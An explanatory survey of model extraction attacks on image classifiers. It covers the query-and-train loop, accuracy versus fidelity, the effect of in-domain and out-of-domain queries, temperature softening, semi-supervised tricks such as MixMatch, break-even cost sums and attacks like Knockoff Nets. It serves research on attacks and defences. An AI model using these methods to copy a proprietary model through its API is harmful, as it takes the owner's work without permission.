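# Model extraction attacks on neural networks and defences for high-dimensional inputs

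## What it means to copy a model through its answers

In a model extraction attack, also called model stealing, an attacker sends inputs to a machine-learning model, records its answers, and uses the pairs to build a second model that behaves like the first. The model under attack is the victim model, and the one the attacker builds is the copy (also called a surrogate, substitute or clone). The usual target in the research is an image classifier, which assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) gathered 97 papers on copying the behaviour of models, and 47 of them describe attacks on image classifiers.

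The attacker gets access through a prediction service, which is a model that its owner runs on a server and lets other people use over the internet, usually for a fee per query. Customers send inputs and get answers back, while the model's internals and training data stay with the owner. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists image labelling as free for the first 1,000 images in a month and $1.50 per thousand after that, so labelling 50,000 images in one month would cost $73.50. The owner of a specialised model might well charge more than Google does for this general-purpose labeller.

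In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained models in their own accounts on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML, then attacked them through the public interface as an outsider would. At Amazon, 650 queries were enough to copy a model that recognised handwritten digits, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. That model was a logistic regression, which does little more than add up weighted inputs, whereas most later work attacks neural networks.

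### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a sequence of simple numerical operations called layers. Training on examples sets the network's adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer multiplies its input a by a grid of weights A, adds a list of numbers b, and applies a fixed non-linear function g, giving g(Aa + b). The most common choice of g is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

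The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns those scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The results serve as the model's probabilities, and the model predicts the class with the largest one. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest probability, so a tiny change to the input can change the prediction. Copying a classifier's predictions amounts to finding its decision boundaries.

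### The attack loop

The attacker chooses some inputs, sends each one to the victim and stores the answer next to it. These pairs make up the transfer set. The attacker then trains the copy on the transfer set just as anyone trains a classifier, with the victim's answers standing in for the true labels. In practice that means adjusting the copy's weights to reduce the cross-entropy, averaged over the transfer set:

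−Σₖ vₖ(x) · log cₖ(x)

Here vₖ(x) and cₖ(x) are the probabilities that the victim and the copy give to class k. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the victim returns only its predicted class, the attacker sets vₖ(x) to 1 for that class and 0 for the rest.

Some attacks train the copy in a single pass, while others work in rounds and use the partly trained copy to guide the choice of new inputs. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) describes an attack of the second kind that starts with a small seed set of natural inputs. In each round, the attacker trains the copy on everything the victim has labelled so far, makes an altered version of each input in the set, and queries the victim on the new versions. The set doubles each round, so 100 seed images become 6,400 after six rounds. The attack ends when the attacker has used up the query budget,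 which is the number of inputs they can or will send.

Copying a model through its answers works because, as Jagielski and Papernot (2020) point out in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'*, the owner got the model by running a learning algorithm on labelled data, and somebody else can do the same. Labels are usually the expensive part, and the victim's model supplies them. But each label requires a query, and queries cost money and may expose the attacker, so much of the work in designing an attack goes into reducing their number. Engineers legitimately use nearly the same procedure, called knowledge distillation, to train a small network on the outputs of a large one that they own. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) uses the term "multi-account distillation threat" for attacks that spread the queries over many accounts, and campaigns to copy language models in this way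 made news in 2026.

### What the attacker holds, sees and wants

Two attacks that share this loop can differ enormously in difficulty, and much of the difference depends on which inputs the attacker has. In-domain inputs come from the same distribution as the victim's training data, or a similar one. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) gives the example of face photographs used to attack a face recogniser. Out-of-domain inputs come from a different distribution, such as street scenes sent to that recogniser. An attacker with no real images has to query with synthetic ones, either random noise or pictures produced by a second network, called a generator.

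In practice, it is not always clear which kind of data an attacker has. Some experimenters split a dataset in half, train the victim on one half and give the attacker the other. Oliynyk and colleagues count this as the victim's original data because both halves come from the same distribution, even though the images differ. They also found "data-free" attacks that use a generator pretrained on real images, so these attacks still depend indirectly on real data.

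Services differ in how much information each answer reveals. The most informative answer is a probability vector, which gives a number for every class. Many services send only the top few classes. Google Cloud, for example, returns ten labels by default, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The least informative is a label-only answer. For a ten-class problem, a probability vector contains nine independent numbers (the tenth follows, since they add up to 1), whereas a label-only answer picks one of ten options.

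The logistic regressions of Tramèr and colleagues show what the extra numbers are worth. With d input features, such a model has d weights w and one constant β, and its probability p satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

Each answer thus gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so an attacker can recover all the parameters of a model with ten features from eleven suitable queries. When the same team used only labels, their attacks on neural networks and multiclass regressions needed up to 100 times as many queries.

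Attackers also have different goals. Some want accuracy, meaning a copy that gives the right answers, while others want fidelity, meaning a copy that gives the victim's answers even when they are wrong. The most ambitious goal is exact recovery, which means reconstructing the victim's weights up to changes that leave its function the same.

All this makes published attacks hard to compare. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 image papers by the attacker's data, the type of answer, and whether the copy shares the victim's architecture (the arrangement of its layers). A quarter of the 24 possible combinations had no papers, and the papers more often studied attackers who know little. An attack that succeeds with little knowledge is more alarming because more people could carry it out, but a well-informed attacker is a better test of a defence because that is the worst case the defence has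 to withstand.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Take N test inputs x₁ to x_N with true classes y₁ to y_N. Write v(x) for the class the victim predicts and c(x) for the class the copy predicts. Then

accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 𝟙{c(xᵢ) = yᵢ}

fidelity = (1/N) · Σᵢ 𝟙{c(xᵢ) = v(xᵢ)}

where 𝟙{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. An attacker without true labels can still measure fidelity, by holding back some of the victim's answers from training.

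Suppose the victim sorts ten photographs into cats and dogs and gets three wrong. Here are its answers next to those of two possible copies.

| Images | True class | Victim | Copy A | Copy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | cat | cat | dog | dog |
| 2–5 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 6–7 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 8–10 | dog | cat | dog | cat |
| Accuracy | | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Fidelity | | | 60% | 90% |

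Copy A misclassifies only image 1, so its accuracy is 90%, higher than the victim's. It agrees with the victim only on images 2 to 7, so its fidelity is 60%. Copy B also misclassifies image 1, but it repeats all three of the victim's mistakes, so its accuracy is 60% and its fidelity is 90%.

A copy's accuracy and fidelity can differ by at most the victim's error rate, which is 30% in the example. Where the victim is right, the copy is correct exactly when it agrees with the victim, so only the victim's errors can cause a difference. For a good victim, the two measures are nearly equal. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a classifier with 95.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The best copy after 4,000 queries had 93.29% accuracy and 93.99% fidelity.

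A fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on. In another experiment, on small greyscale pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's exact training data and training procedure and varied only the random choices made during training. The copies agreed with the victim on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to fool the victim, and 60.2% of images made of random pixels.

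Even on ordinary inputs, copies with similarly high average fidelity can disagree about many individuals. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then made thousands of slight variants of the copy by switching off a few of its units at random. Among variants with similarly high fidelity to the victim, they could find one that contradicted the original copy on 8 to 10% of people. Because all the variants came from a single copy, the result shows how much models with high fidelity can differ, but not how much the copies from two separate thefts would differ.

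### Why anyone would copy a model

Jagielski and colleagues divide attackers by motive into theft and reconnaissance, and *Dagger* (2026), an attack on networks that process graphs, still treats that division as standard. The thief wants to use a model without paying to build or rent one. Building a model means collecting data, paying people to label it, trying out designs and buying computation. The thief's goal is therefore accuracy. A thief would choose copy A over copy B, and would be glad that it is more accurate than the victim.

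In reconnaissance, the attacker uses the copy to prepare a further attack on the victim. A common method is the adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the classifier get it wrong. Such images are much easier to make with access to the weights, so the attacker makes them on the copy and then sends them to the victim. They fool the victim only if the two models have similar decision boundaries, so this attacker needs fidelity and would choose copy B. Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data, also works better on a copy that closely reproduces the victim's confidence.

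Many papers measure a copy's usefulness for reconnaissance more directly by transferability, the share of adversarial examples made on the copy that also fool the victim. These scores are hard to compare because papers set different limits on how much an input can be altered, and a larger alteration fools a model more easily whatever the quality of the copy. In the 12 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues checked, the limit ranged from 0.01 to 0.9.

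### From ten numbers to 150,528

A tabular model takes a short list of named features, such as age and income. With ten features, an attacker can try every combination of a low and a high value for each in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries. The attacker can also easily make up believable inputs. Tramèr and colleagues found that services told customers the names and types of the features, and that BigML also gave the range, mean and standard deviation of each.

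An attacker cannot query a model on every possible image. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a 32 by 32 image, the size used in CIFAR-10, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A 224 by 224 image, a common size for the 1,000-class ImageNet collection, has 150,528. Even if each number in the smaller image could take only two values, trying every combination would take 2³⁰⁷² queries, a number with 925 digits.

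Almost no points in that space are recognisable images. An attacker who picks every pixel at random gets static, and no realistic number of attempts will produce a picture of a cat. Blending real pictures is not a reliable alternative. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) notes that the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, tried to measure how little of pixel space natural images occupy. They estimated the images' intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which data varies, from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. These distances depend on the dimension because doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many points on a flat sheet, and 2ᵐ times as many in m dimensions.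 Their estimates were 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used.

Those numbers are probably too low. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, note that distance-based estimates tend to fall below the true dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the shortfall as severe. It cites a newer method that gives 66 for handwritten 1s and 152 for handwritten 9s, while Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13 for the whole set of digits. Even 152 is far below the 784 pixels in each image, and a set with fewer dimensions than the space around it fills practically none of that space, much as a sheet of paper fills practically none of a room.

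The number of queries needed to copy a model seems to depend on the intrinsic dimension of the inputs rather than the number of pixels. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell apart computer-generated pictures of two dog breeds. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with the intrinsic dimension held at 128, hardly changed how many training examples the network needed. Raising the intrinsic dimension from 16 to 128 at a fixed picture size did increase the number. These were ordinary classifiers, but an attacker trains a copy in the same way. An attacker who already has in-domain inputs can send the same kind of queries as the victim's customers, and doesn't have to search the other 150,000 or so directions in the input space.

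## Copying an image classifier with in-domain inputs

An attacker who has in-domain images but no labels can run the basic attack almost unchanged, by querying the victim on some or all of the images and training the copy on the victim's outputs. The quality of the copy depends mainly on how many images the attacker has, how closely they match the victim's training data, and how well the attacker trains the copy.

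### Collecting the images

In-domain images of everyday subjects are easy to get. Atli, Szyller and colleagues point out in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) that anyone who knows what a service does can get suitable images from public research datasets, search engines or companies that sell data.

Those pictures will rarely be the ones the victim's owner used. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, measured how much that matters. They trained victims on CIFAR-10 and copied them from label-only answers, using either the CIFAR-10 training images or pictures from CINIC-10, a harder collection with the same ten classes. Their best victim scored 97.14% on the CIFAR-10 test images. Copies of it, built on a mid-sized network called ResNet-18, had these accuracies on the same test:

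| Queries | CIFAR-10 images | CINIC-10 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 82.56% | 73.20% |
| 5,000 | 88.73% | 83.81% |
| 10,000 | 92.07% | 86.13% |
| 20,000 | 93.87% | 89.01% |
| 45,000 | 95.39% | 91.44% |

The attacker with CINIC-10 images scores about nine points lower than the attacker with the original images at 1,000 queries, and four points lower at 45,000. Using 45,000 CINIC-10 images works slightly worse than using 10,000 originals. So an attacker can largely make up for imperfect images by sending more of them, at least when the classes match.

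This attacker would also underestimate how often the copy agrees with the victim. The copy made with 45,000 queries agreed with the victim on 83.48% of the CINIC-10 images held back from training, but on 91.76% of the CIFAR-10 test images, which are easier and closer to what the victim's customers would send.

### Querying the victim

The attacker can pick images at random or try to choose the most useful ones, which is called active learning. A common rule, as Jagielski and Papernot explain, is to query the images on which the partly trained copy is least certain. Choosing well reduces the number of queries needed, but Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that having in-domain images affects the outcome more than the rule for choosing among them.

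In-domain queries are also hard to detect, because they look like a customer's queries and a detector that searches for unusual inputs won't flag them. Shafran and colleagues regard an attacker who can sample only in-domain inputs as the strongest possible, because the owner can't stop such an attacker without also giving worse answers to honest customers. Owners may not be trying very hard to prevent copying anyway. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) tracked over several years commercial services that recognise emotions in faces, and found no clear sign that the companies had added defences against copying.

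### Training the copy

An attacker can start from a public network already trained on ImageNet and continue training it on the transfer set. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 82.56% after 1,000 queries, while a smaller network trained from scratch on the same queries reached 48.08%. After 45,000 queries, the gap had shrunk to about five points. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains most of it when queries are few.

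If the victim returns probability vectors, the attacker can also get more out of each answer by softening it. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, so that a typical vector puts nearly all its weight on one class and hardly differs from a label. Softening makes the small probabilities count for more. With a temperature τ above 1, each probability pᵢ becomes

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

If a victim gives 98% to cat, 1.5% to dog and 0.5% to truck, softening at τ = 10 changes these probabilities to 44.5%, 29.3% and 26.2%. This gives the copy a clear signal that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck. The attacker softens the copy's probabilities in the same way before comparing them with the victim's.

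Engineers who distil their own networks soften answers by dividing the logits by τ before applying softmax, and an attacker doesn't have the logits. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, prove that this makes no difference. The logarithm of pᵢ equals the logit zᵢ minus a quantity that is the same for every class. Dividing by τ keeps it the same for every class, and softmax gives the same result when all its inputs shift by the same amount, so

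softmax(log p / τ) = softmax(z / τ)

and the left-hand side is the formula above. Zhu and colleagues present this as new to model extraction, but Jagielski and colleagues had applied the same operation to a victim's answers in 2019, at a much milder temperature of 1.5.

Zhu and colleagues queried a CIFAR-10 victim with 50,000 in-domain images. A plain attack gave a copy with 91.56% accuracy, and stronger softening, with τ = 100, raised that to 94.11%. Adding a first stage of training on smaller, randomly cropped versions of the images cut the running time by about 13% and raised the copy's accuracy to 95.48%, above the victim's 94.97%.

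### How much the victim's own images are worth

Most earlier papers varied the attacker's images, the rule for choosing queries and the number of queries together, which made it hard to tell why one attack beat another. To separate these factors, Shafran and colleagues gave the attacker a random share of the victim's training images, without labels, and let the victim return full probability vectors. They varied the share and, in some runs, added out-of-domain queries.

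The CIFAR-10 victim model had an accuracy of 95.54%. A copy made with 10% of the training images reached 79.21%, and one made with 50% reached 92.09%. When the attacker already had half the images, adding out-of-domain queries raised accuracy by at most 1.4%. Many published attacks mix a few in-domain images with many others and credit the method for the result, but by this measurement, most of the copy's accuracy came from the in-domain images.

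Oliynyk and colleagues got 88.73% from 5,000 label-only answers with a pretrained network, so 79.21% is not the most that 5,000 in-domain queries can achieve. An attacker can do better still by also using the images that they never send as queries.

### Using the images the attacker never sends

An attacker who can collect 5,000 in-domain images can often collect 50,000, but may want to pay for only a few thousand queries. The attacker can still use the other images through semi-supervised learning, which trains a network on a small labelled set together with a large unlabelled one. The labelled set is the transfer set, and the unlabelled set is the remaining images.

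Jagielski and colleagues tested MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (2023) describes in the context of model extraction. At each training step, the attacker takes equal batches of queried and unqueried images. The attacker makes several altered versions of each unqueried image, for example by shifting or mirroring it, runs the current copy on all of them and averages the resulting probabilities. The attacker then applies the softening formula to the average with a temperature below 1, which sharpens the probabilities instead. At τ = 0.5, an average of 60%, 30% and 10% becomes 78%, 20% and 2%. The attacker uses this sharpened average as the image's guessed label.

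The attacker then blends random pairs of images, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x′ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂  and  y′ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. These blends don't look like natural pictures, but that doesn't matter because the attacker uses them only to train the copy and never sends them to the victim. The training objective adds the cross-entropy on the queried batch to the squared difference between the copy's probabilities and the guessed labels on the unqueried batch.

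Jagielski and colleagues compared MixMatch with ordinary training on the queried images alone. They used the CIFAR-10 victim described earlier, with 95.75% accuracy, and another for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 97.36%. The copies had these accuracies:

| Images used in training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, queried only | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
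| CIFAR-10, all (MixMatch) | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |
| SVHN, queried only | 79.25% | 89.47% | 94.25% |
| SVHN, all (MixMatch) | 95.82% | 96.87% | 97.07% |

On both datasets, 250 queries with MixMatch gave better results than 4,000 without it. This matters because deployed models may allow few queries. In their review of the field, Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey in which the limit could be below 1,000 or even below 100, and few published attacks work within such limits.

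The MixMatch figures are best read as what an attacker could achieve with ideal unlabelled images, because the experiment used the victim's entire training set with the labels removed (50,000 images for CIFAR-10). A real attacker would have only similar images, and semi-supervised methods can do badly when the unlabelled images differ from those the model has to classify.

### A victim trained on a billion images

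Classifiers that sort small images into ten classes are easy targets. Jagielski and colleagues also attacked a classifier with 193 million weights, trained by its owner on a billion Instagram images that outsiders could not obtain. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, its most probable class was correct for 84.2% of test images. Its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class was among its five most probable, was 97.2%.

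The attacker had the public ImageNet training images and ignored their labels. In one version of the attack, the attacker queried the victim on a tenth of them, about 130,000, and in the other on all 1.3 million. Since ImageNet does come with labels, the experimenters could train the same network on those instead and see whether the victim's answers were any better. The larger of the two networks they tried had these top-5 accuracies:

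| Source of the labels | 130,000 images | 1.3 million images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet's own labels | 83.50% | 93.70% |
| Victim's probability vectors | 84.81% | 94.26% |
| Victim's top five probabilities only | 85.00% | 94.21% |
| ImageNet's own labels, plus rotation task | 85.10% | |
| Victim's probability vectors, plus rotation task | 86.17% | |

The rotation task is another way of learning from unqueried images. The attacker turns each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trains the copy to tell which turn it was, alongside its main job. The added loss is

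(1 / 4N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ H(f(Rⱼ(xᵢ)), j)

where N is the number of images, Rⱼ is the jth rotation, f is the part of the copy that predicts rotations and H is the cross-entropy. No one has to label anything, because the attacker knows how far they turned each picture. The blank cells in the table are there because an attacker who queries every image has no unqueried ones left.

Jagielski and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a copy trained on the victim's outputs was more accurate than one trained on ImageNet's labels. This was the case every time. With 1.3 million images, using the victim's outputs instead of the labels lowered the copy's top-5 error from 6.30% to 5.74%, a reduction of about a tenth. Returning only the top five probabilities, as many commercial services do, hardly protected the victim.

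But the copy's error is still twice the victim's 2.8%, so the copy lacks most of the accuracy the victim gained from its billion images. The attacker's images affected the copy's accuracy far more than the victim's outputs did, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Shafran and colleagues. When the copy was trained on the victim's probability vectors, increasing the number of images from 130,000 to 1.3 million added more than nine percentage points. Replacing ImageNet's labels with the victim's added 0.5 to 1.5 points.

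### A copy can be better than the victim and still not match it

Zhu and colleagues' copy was slightly more accurate than its victim, and Oliynyk and colleagues saw larger gains. One of the latter's victims, trained from scratch, had 93.61% accuracy. A copy with the same architecture, but pretrained on ImageNet, reached 96.67% accuracy after 45,000 queries, though its fidelity was only 93.50%.

More than three-quarters of the disagreements between the copy and the victim were on inputs the victim misclassified. The copy matched the victim's answer on 98.44% of the inputs the victim classified correctly, but on only 21.13% of those it got wrong. A network learns regular patterns more easily than exceptions, and a mistake often depends on chance details of the victim's training that can't be inferred from the transfer set. When Oliynyk and colleagues attacked a victim that had also started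 from ImageNet weights, the copy reproduced 51.40% of its mistakes. They suspect that networks with the same kind of initialization make similar mistakes.

A more accurate victim is easier to copy faithfully because it makes fewer mistakes that the copy could fail to reproduce. However, more in-domain data will not produce an exact copy. Jagielski and colleagues trained clothing classifiers on identical data and found that they agreed on 93.4% of test images. Fixing the random choices in training as well raised agreement only to 93.7%. The remaining disagreement came from tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out arithmetic. Copying with in-domain inputs suits a thief much better than someone preparing a further attack.

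### The victim as a labelling service

Shafran and colleagues trained copies on the same in-domain images with the true labels, the victim's labels or the victim's probability vectors, and the copies were almost equally good. This suggests that the attacker got nothing from the victim that a person with a list of the ten classes couldn't have provided. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the threat of model extraction is often exaggerated, because the attacker pays about as much as the owner did.

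They also argue more generally that an attacker has to know which inputs are in-domain to choose useful queries. An attacker who knows that and also has labels can train a classifier without the victim, while one without labels gets little else from the victim. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence, overstates this by calling extraction unnecessary for anyone with enough samples from the victim's training distribution. Unlabelled samples can't be used to train a classifier until someone labels them, so whether extraction is worthwhile depends on the cost of labelling.

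The design of the experiment may also partly explain the finding about labels. The attacker's images came from the victim's own training set, and a network usually classifies its training images correctly and with high confidence. The victim's labels would therefore be nearly identical to the true ones, and its probability vectors nearly identical to labels. The vectors should contain more information on new images. The results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that the vectors can be more useful than plain training shows, since softening alone added two and a half points.

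Shafran and colleagues then put a price on the attack. Let n be the number of images the owner labels, p the price of a label and k the cost of collecting an image, and let nₐ, pₐ and kₐ be the same quantities for the attacker, with pₐ now the price of a query. Stealing the model is cheaper than building it when

nₐ(pₐ + kₐ) < n(p + k)

For CIFAR-10 they treat collecting images as free, since anyone can download pictures of cats and trucks. Labelling all 60,000 images (including the 10,000 test images) at Amazon's price of 4 cents each would cost $2,400. An attacker who sends 3,000 in-domain images therefore breaks even at $2,400 / 3,000 = $0.80 a query. An attacker who has no real images and needs 20 million synthetic queries breaks even at $0.00012 a query. Even Google's rate for general image labelling, $0.0015 an image, is more than twelve times that.

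The result depends on the price of labels. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) cites 1.2 cents an image from Amazon's price list. At that price, the owner's labelling bill is $720, and the break-even points fall to $0.24 for in-domain queries and $0.000036 for synthetic ones. At either label price, copying the model still looks much cheaper than labelling the data if the queries are in-domain, and far too expensive if they are synthetic.

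But the $0.80 figure makes the attack look better than it is, because the comparison is only fair if the copy is about as good as the victim, and in the same paper even 5,000 in-domain images left the copy 16 points short. MixMatch gets within two and a half points of the victim with 4,000 queries, for a break-even price of $0.60, provided the attacker can collect the other 46,000 images.

The attack's savings should also be measured against the price of human labels rather than the owner's bill. An attacker who has the images and knows about MixMatch could pay people to label the same 4,000 pictures, for $160 at 4 cents each or $48 at 1.2 cents. The attack replaces only those labels, so it can't save more than that. By this measure, an in-domain attacker breaks even when a query costs the same as a human label.

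The victim can serve as a cheap, fast labelling service. At Google's rate, labelling 50,000 images costs $73.50, compared with $600 to $2,000 for human labels, although Google's general labeller wouldn't sort them into the attacker's classes. But for pictures that anyone can label, the attacker saves at most a couple of thousand dollars, which hardly justifies the risk of a lawsuit.

None of these sums includes the cost of designing and training the model. Jagielski and colleagues say that finding the best architecture, training algorithm and settings often costs more than training the final model. The attacker also has to train a network, but can often start from a published design. Oliynyk and colleagues consider the true cost of building a model from scratch an open question, so no one can say exactly how much an attacker saves.

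### When labels are expensive

Medical images are the obvious test of the labelling argument, because only a specialist can label them. If a radiologist charged, for illustration, $5 per image, labelling 5,000 images would cost $25,000. An attacker who could instead query the victim model for a few cents per image would save nearly all of that.

Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, tried such an attack on a classifier that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. The classifier, trained on 1,255 images from 218 patients, had 90.16% accuracy. The attacker had no access to those images but could use 15,800 frames from 64 public ultrasound videos of the same organ. The attacker could make up to 5,000 queries, and the classifier returned only labels.

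Ordinary training on 5,000 randomly chosen frames gave a copy with 66.39% accuracy. Choosing frames that covered the collection more evenly raised this to 71.31%. FixMatch, an off-the-shelf semi-supervised method, gave 65.57% with random frames, slightly less than ordinary training. Raj and colleagues designed their own method to handle the difference between the public videos and the victim's training images.

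They first train a model, the anchor, on the queried frames only. They then train the copy on all the frames. For an unqueried frame, the target is a mixture of the softened probabilities of the anchor and of a third model, the teacher, whose weights θₜ follow the copy's weights θ꜀ slowly:

θₜ ← 0.999 θₜ + 0.001 θ꜀

The slow average keeps the copy from fitting its own latest errors. The method also ignores any unqueried frame on which the anchor is less than 95% confident, so the copy doesn't train on doubtful guesses. With random frames and the same network as before, accuracy rose from 66.39% to 71.31%. With a different architecture, it rose from 71.31% to 77.05%, the best result.

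Raj and colleagues stress that this copy beat two radiologists, who had scored 70.0% and 68.3% in an earlier study. The copy caught 90% of cancers, far more than either radiologist, but it correctly cleared only 76% of patients without cancer, compared with 87.3% and 81.1% for the radiologists. The models' percentages are consistent with a test set of just 122 images, on which the gain from 71.31% to 77.05% would be seven images.

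The attack shows that expensive labels change the cost calculation, but also that varied images are scarce. The attacker sent four times as many images as the victim's makers had collected and still ended up 13 points behind, probably in part because thousands of frames from 64 videos vary far less than images from thousands of separate patients. In medicine, kₐ is not zero. Raj and colleagues also deliberately ignored the labels (malignant or not) that came with the public videos. A real thief would have used them, and the victim's answers would have been worth less as a result.

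The labelling argument is weakest for models whose outputs people couldn't supply at any price. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes spending under $300, including computation, to copy commercial models that represent a text's meaning as a long list of numbers, which no crowd worker could write down.

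## Copying without in-domain inputs

An attacker may have no in-domain images because the victim model's subject is rare or the attacker doesn't know its classes. They can instead send unrelated photographs or have a second network generate the queries. An attacker with a few in-domain images can also alter them to make more. All three methods work to some degree on small images, but they usually need many more queries or produce a less accurate copy.

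### Sending unrelated photographs

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) assumes an attacker who knows almost nothing about the victim model. The attacker might receive 200 probabilities, for instance, without knowing that they stand for bird species. The attacker sends the victim photographs from a large public collection such as ImageNet and trains a pretrained network to match the probabilities the victim returns. Orekondy and colleagues report making a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. Researchers still use the attack as a standard test (e.g. Baltz and colleagues, 2026).

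Atli and colleagues repeated the attack on five victim models, sending each one 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The victims and the copies were all ResNet-34 networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Victim's task | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 256 | 74.6% | 72.2% | 0.97 |
| Bird species (CUBS) | 200 | 77.2% | 70.9% | 0.92 |
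| Eye disease in diabetics (Diabetic5) | 5 | 71.1% | 53.5% | 0.75 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 0.97 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 0.93 |

The ratios in the original paper were 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82 for the first three victims, so the replication broadly confirms those results. The eye-disease copy did worse in the replication. Atli and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two victims labelled the photographs.

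It is debatable how far out-of-domain these photographs were. Atli and colleagues found that ImageNet shares 42% of the Caltech labels, 1% of the bird species and none of the labels of the other three victims. But they compared only class names. ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog and dozens of kinds of bird, so many of the photographs sent to the CIFAR-10 victim showed things it had learned to recognise. The victim that classified retinal scans, which look like nothing in ImageNet, was the hardest to copy.

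Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, tested the effect of similarity more directly by sending different image collections to one CIFAR-10 victim with 95.5% accuracy. The copy reached 93.5% with images from CIFAR-100, which has other classes but comes from the same parent collection. It reached at most 66.6% with photographs of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits.

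The difficulty of the victim's task matters too. Truong and colleagues copied a classifier of house numbers to over 84% accuracy by sending it only random noise, and they suggest that digits are easier to learn. That may also be why the traffic-sign copy in the table did so well with photographs that contained hardly any traffic signs.

Out-of-domain queries work much better when the victim returns probability vectors instead of only labels. Oliynyk and colleagues list a second result from Atli and colleagues, in which the copy's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 53.6% when the CIFAR-10 victim returned only labels. If the victim labels a house number "truck", the attacker learns little, because the picture isn't a truck. The full vector shows how strongly the picture resembles each of the ten classes.

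Shafran and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave an attacker a few CIFAR-10 training images and made up the rest of a 50,000-query budget with other inputs:

| In-domain images | Other inputs | Labels only | Probability vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | random noise | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| 500 | house numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% |
| 5,000 | random noise | 81.31% | 82.56% |

Probability vectors added 21 points for the attacker with 500 images and noise, but only about one point for the attacker with 5,000 images. Withholding probabilities therefore mainly hinders attackers who lack in-domain images.

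### Choosing which photographs to send

An attacker who picks photographs at random will waste many queries, for example by sending dogs to a classifier of birds. Orekondy and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of their attack, which learns which ImageNet classes are worth sending. Each class z has a score H(z), and the attacker draws a class with probability

π(z) = exp(H(z)) / Σ exp(H(z′))

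where the sum runs over all classes. The attacker sends some photographs of the chosen class, works out a reward r from the answers, and updates the score:

H(z) ← H(z) + α(r − r̄)(1 − π(z))

Here r̄ is the average recent reward, and α is a step size that shrinks as the attacker draws that class more often. The attacker becomes more likely to draw a class again when its reward exceeds r̄.

The reward can combine three measures. The first is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities, since a large gap suggests that the photograph is close to the victim's domain. The second rises when the victim's answers shift towards classes that have come up less often, which keeps the attacker from repeatedly sending the same kind of photograph. The third is the copy's current error on the photograph.

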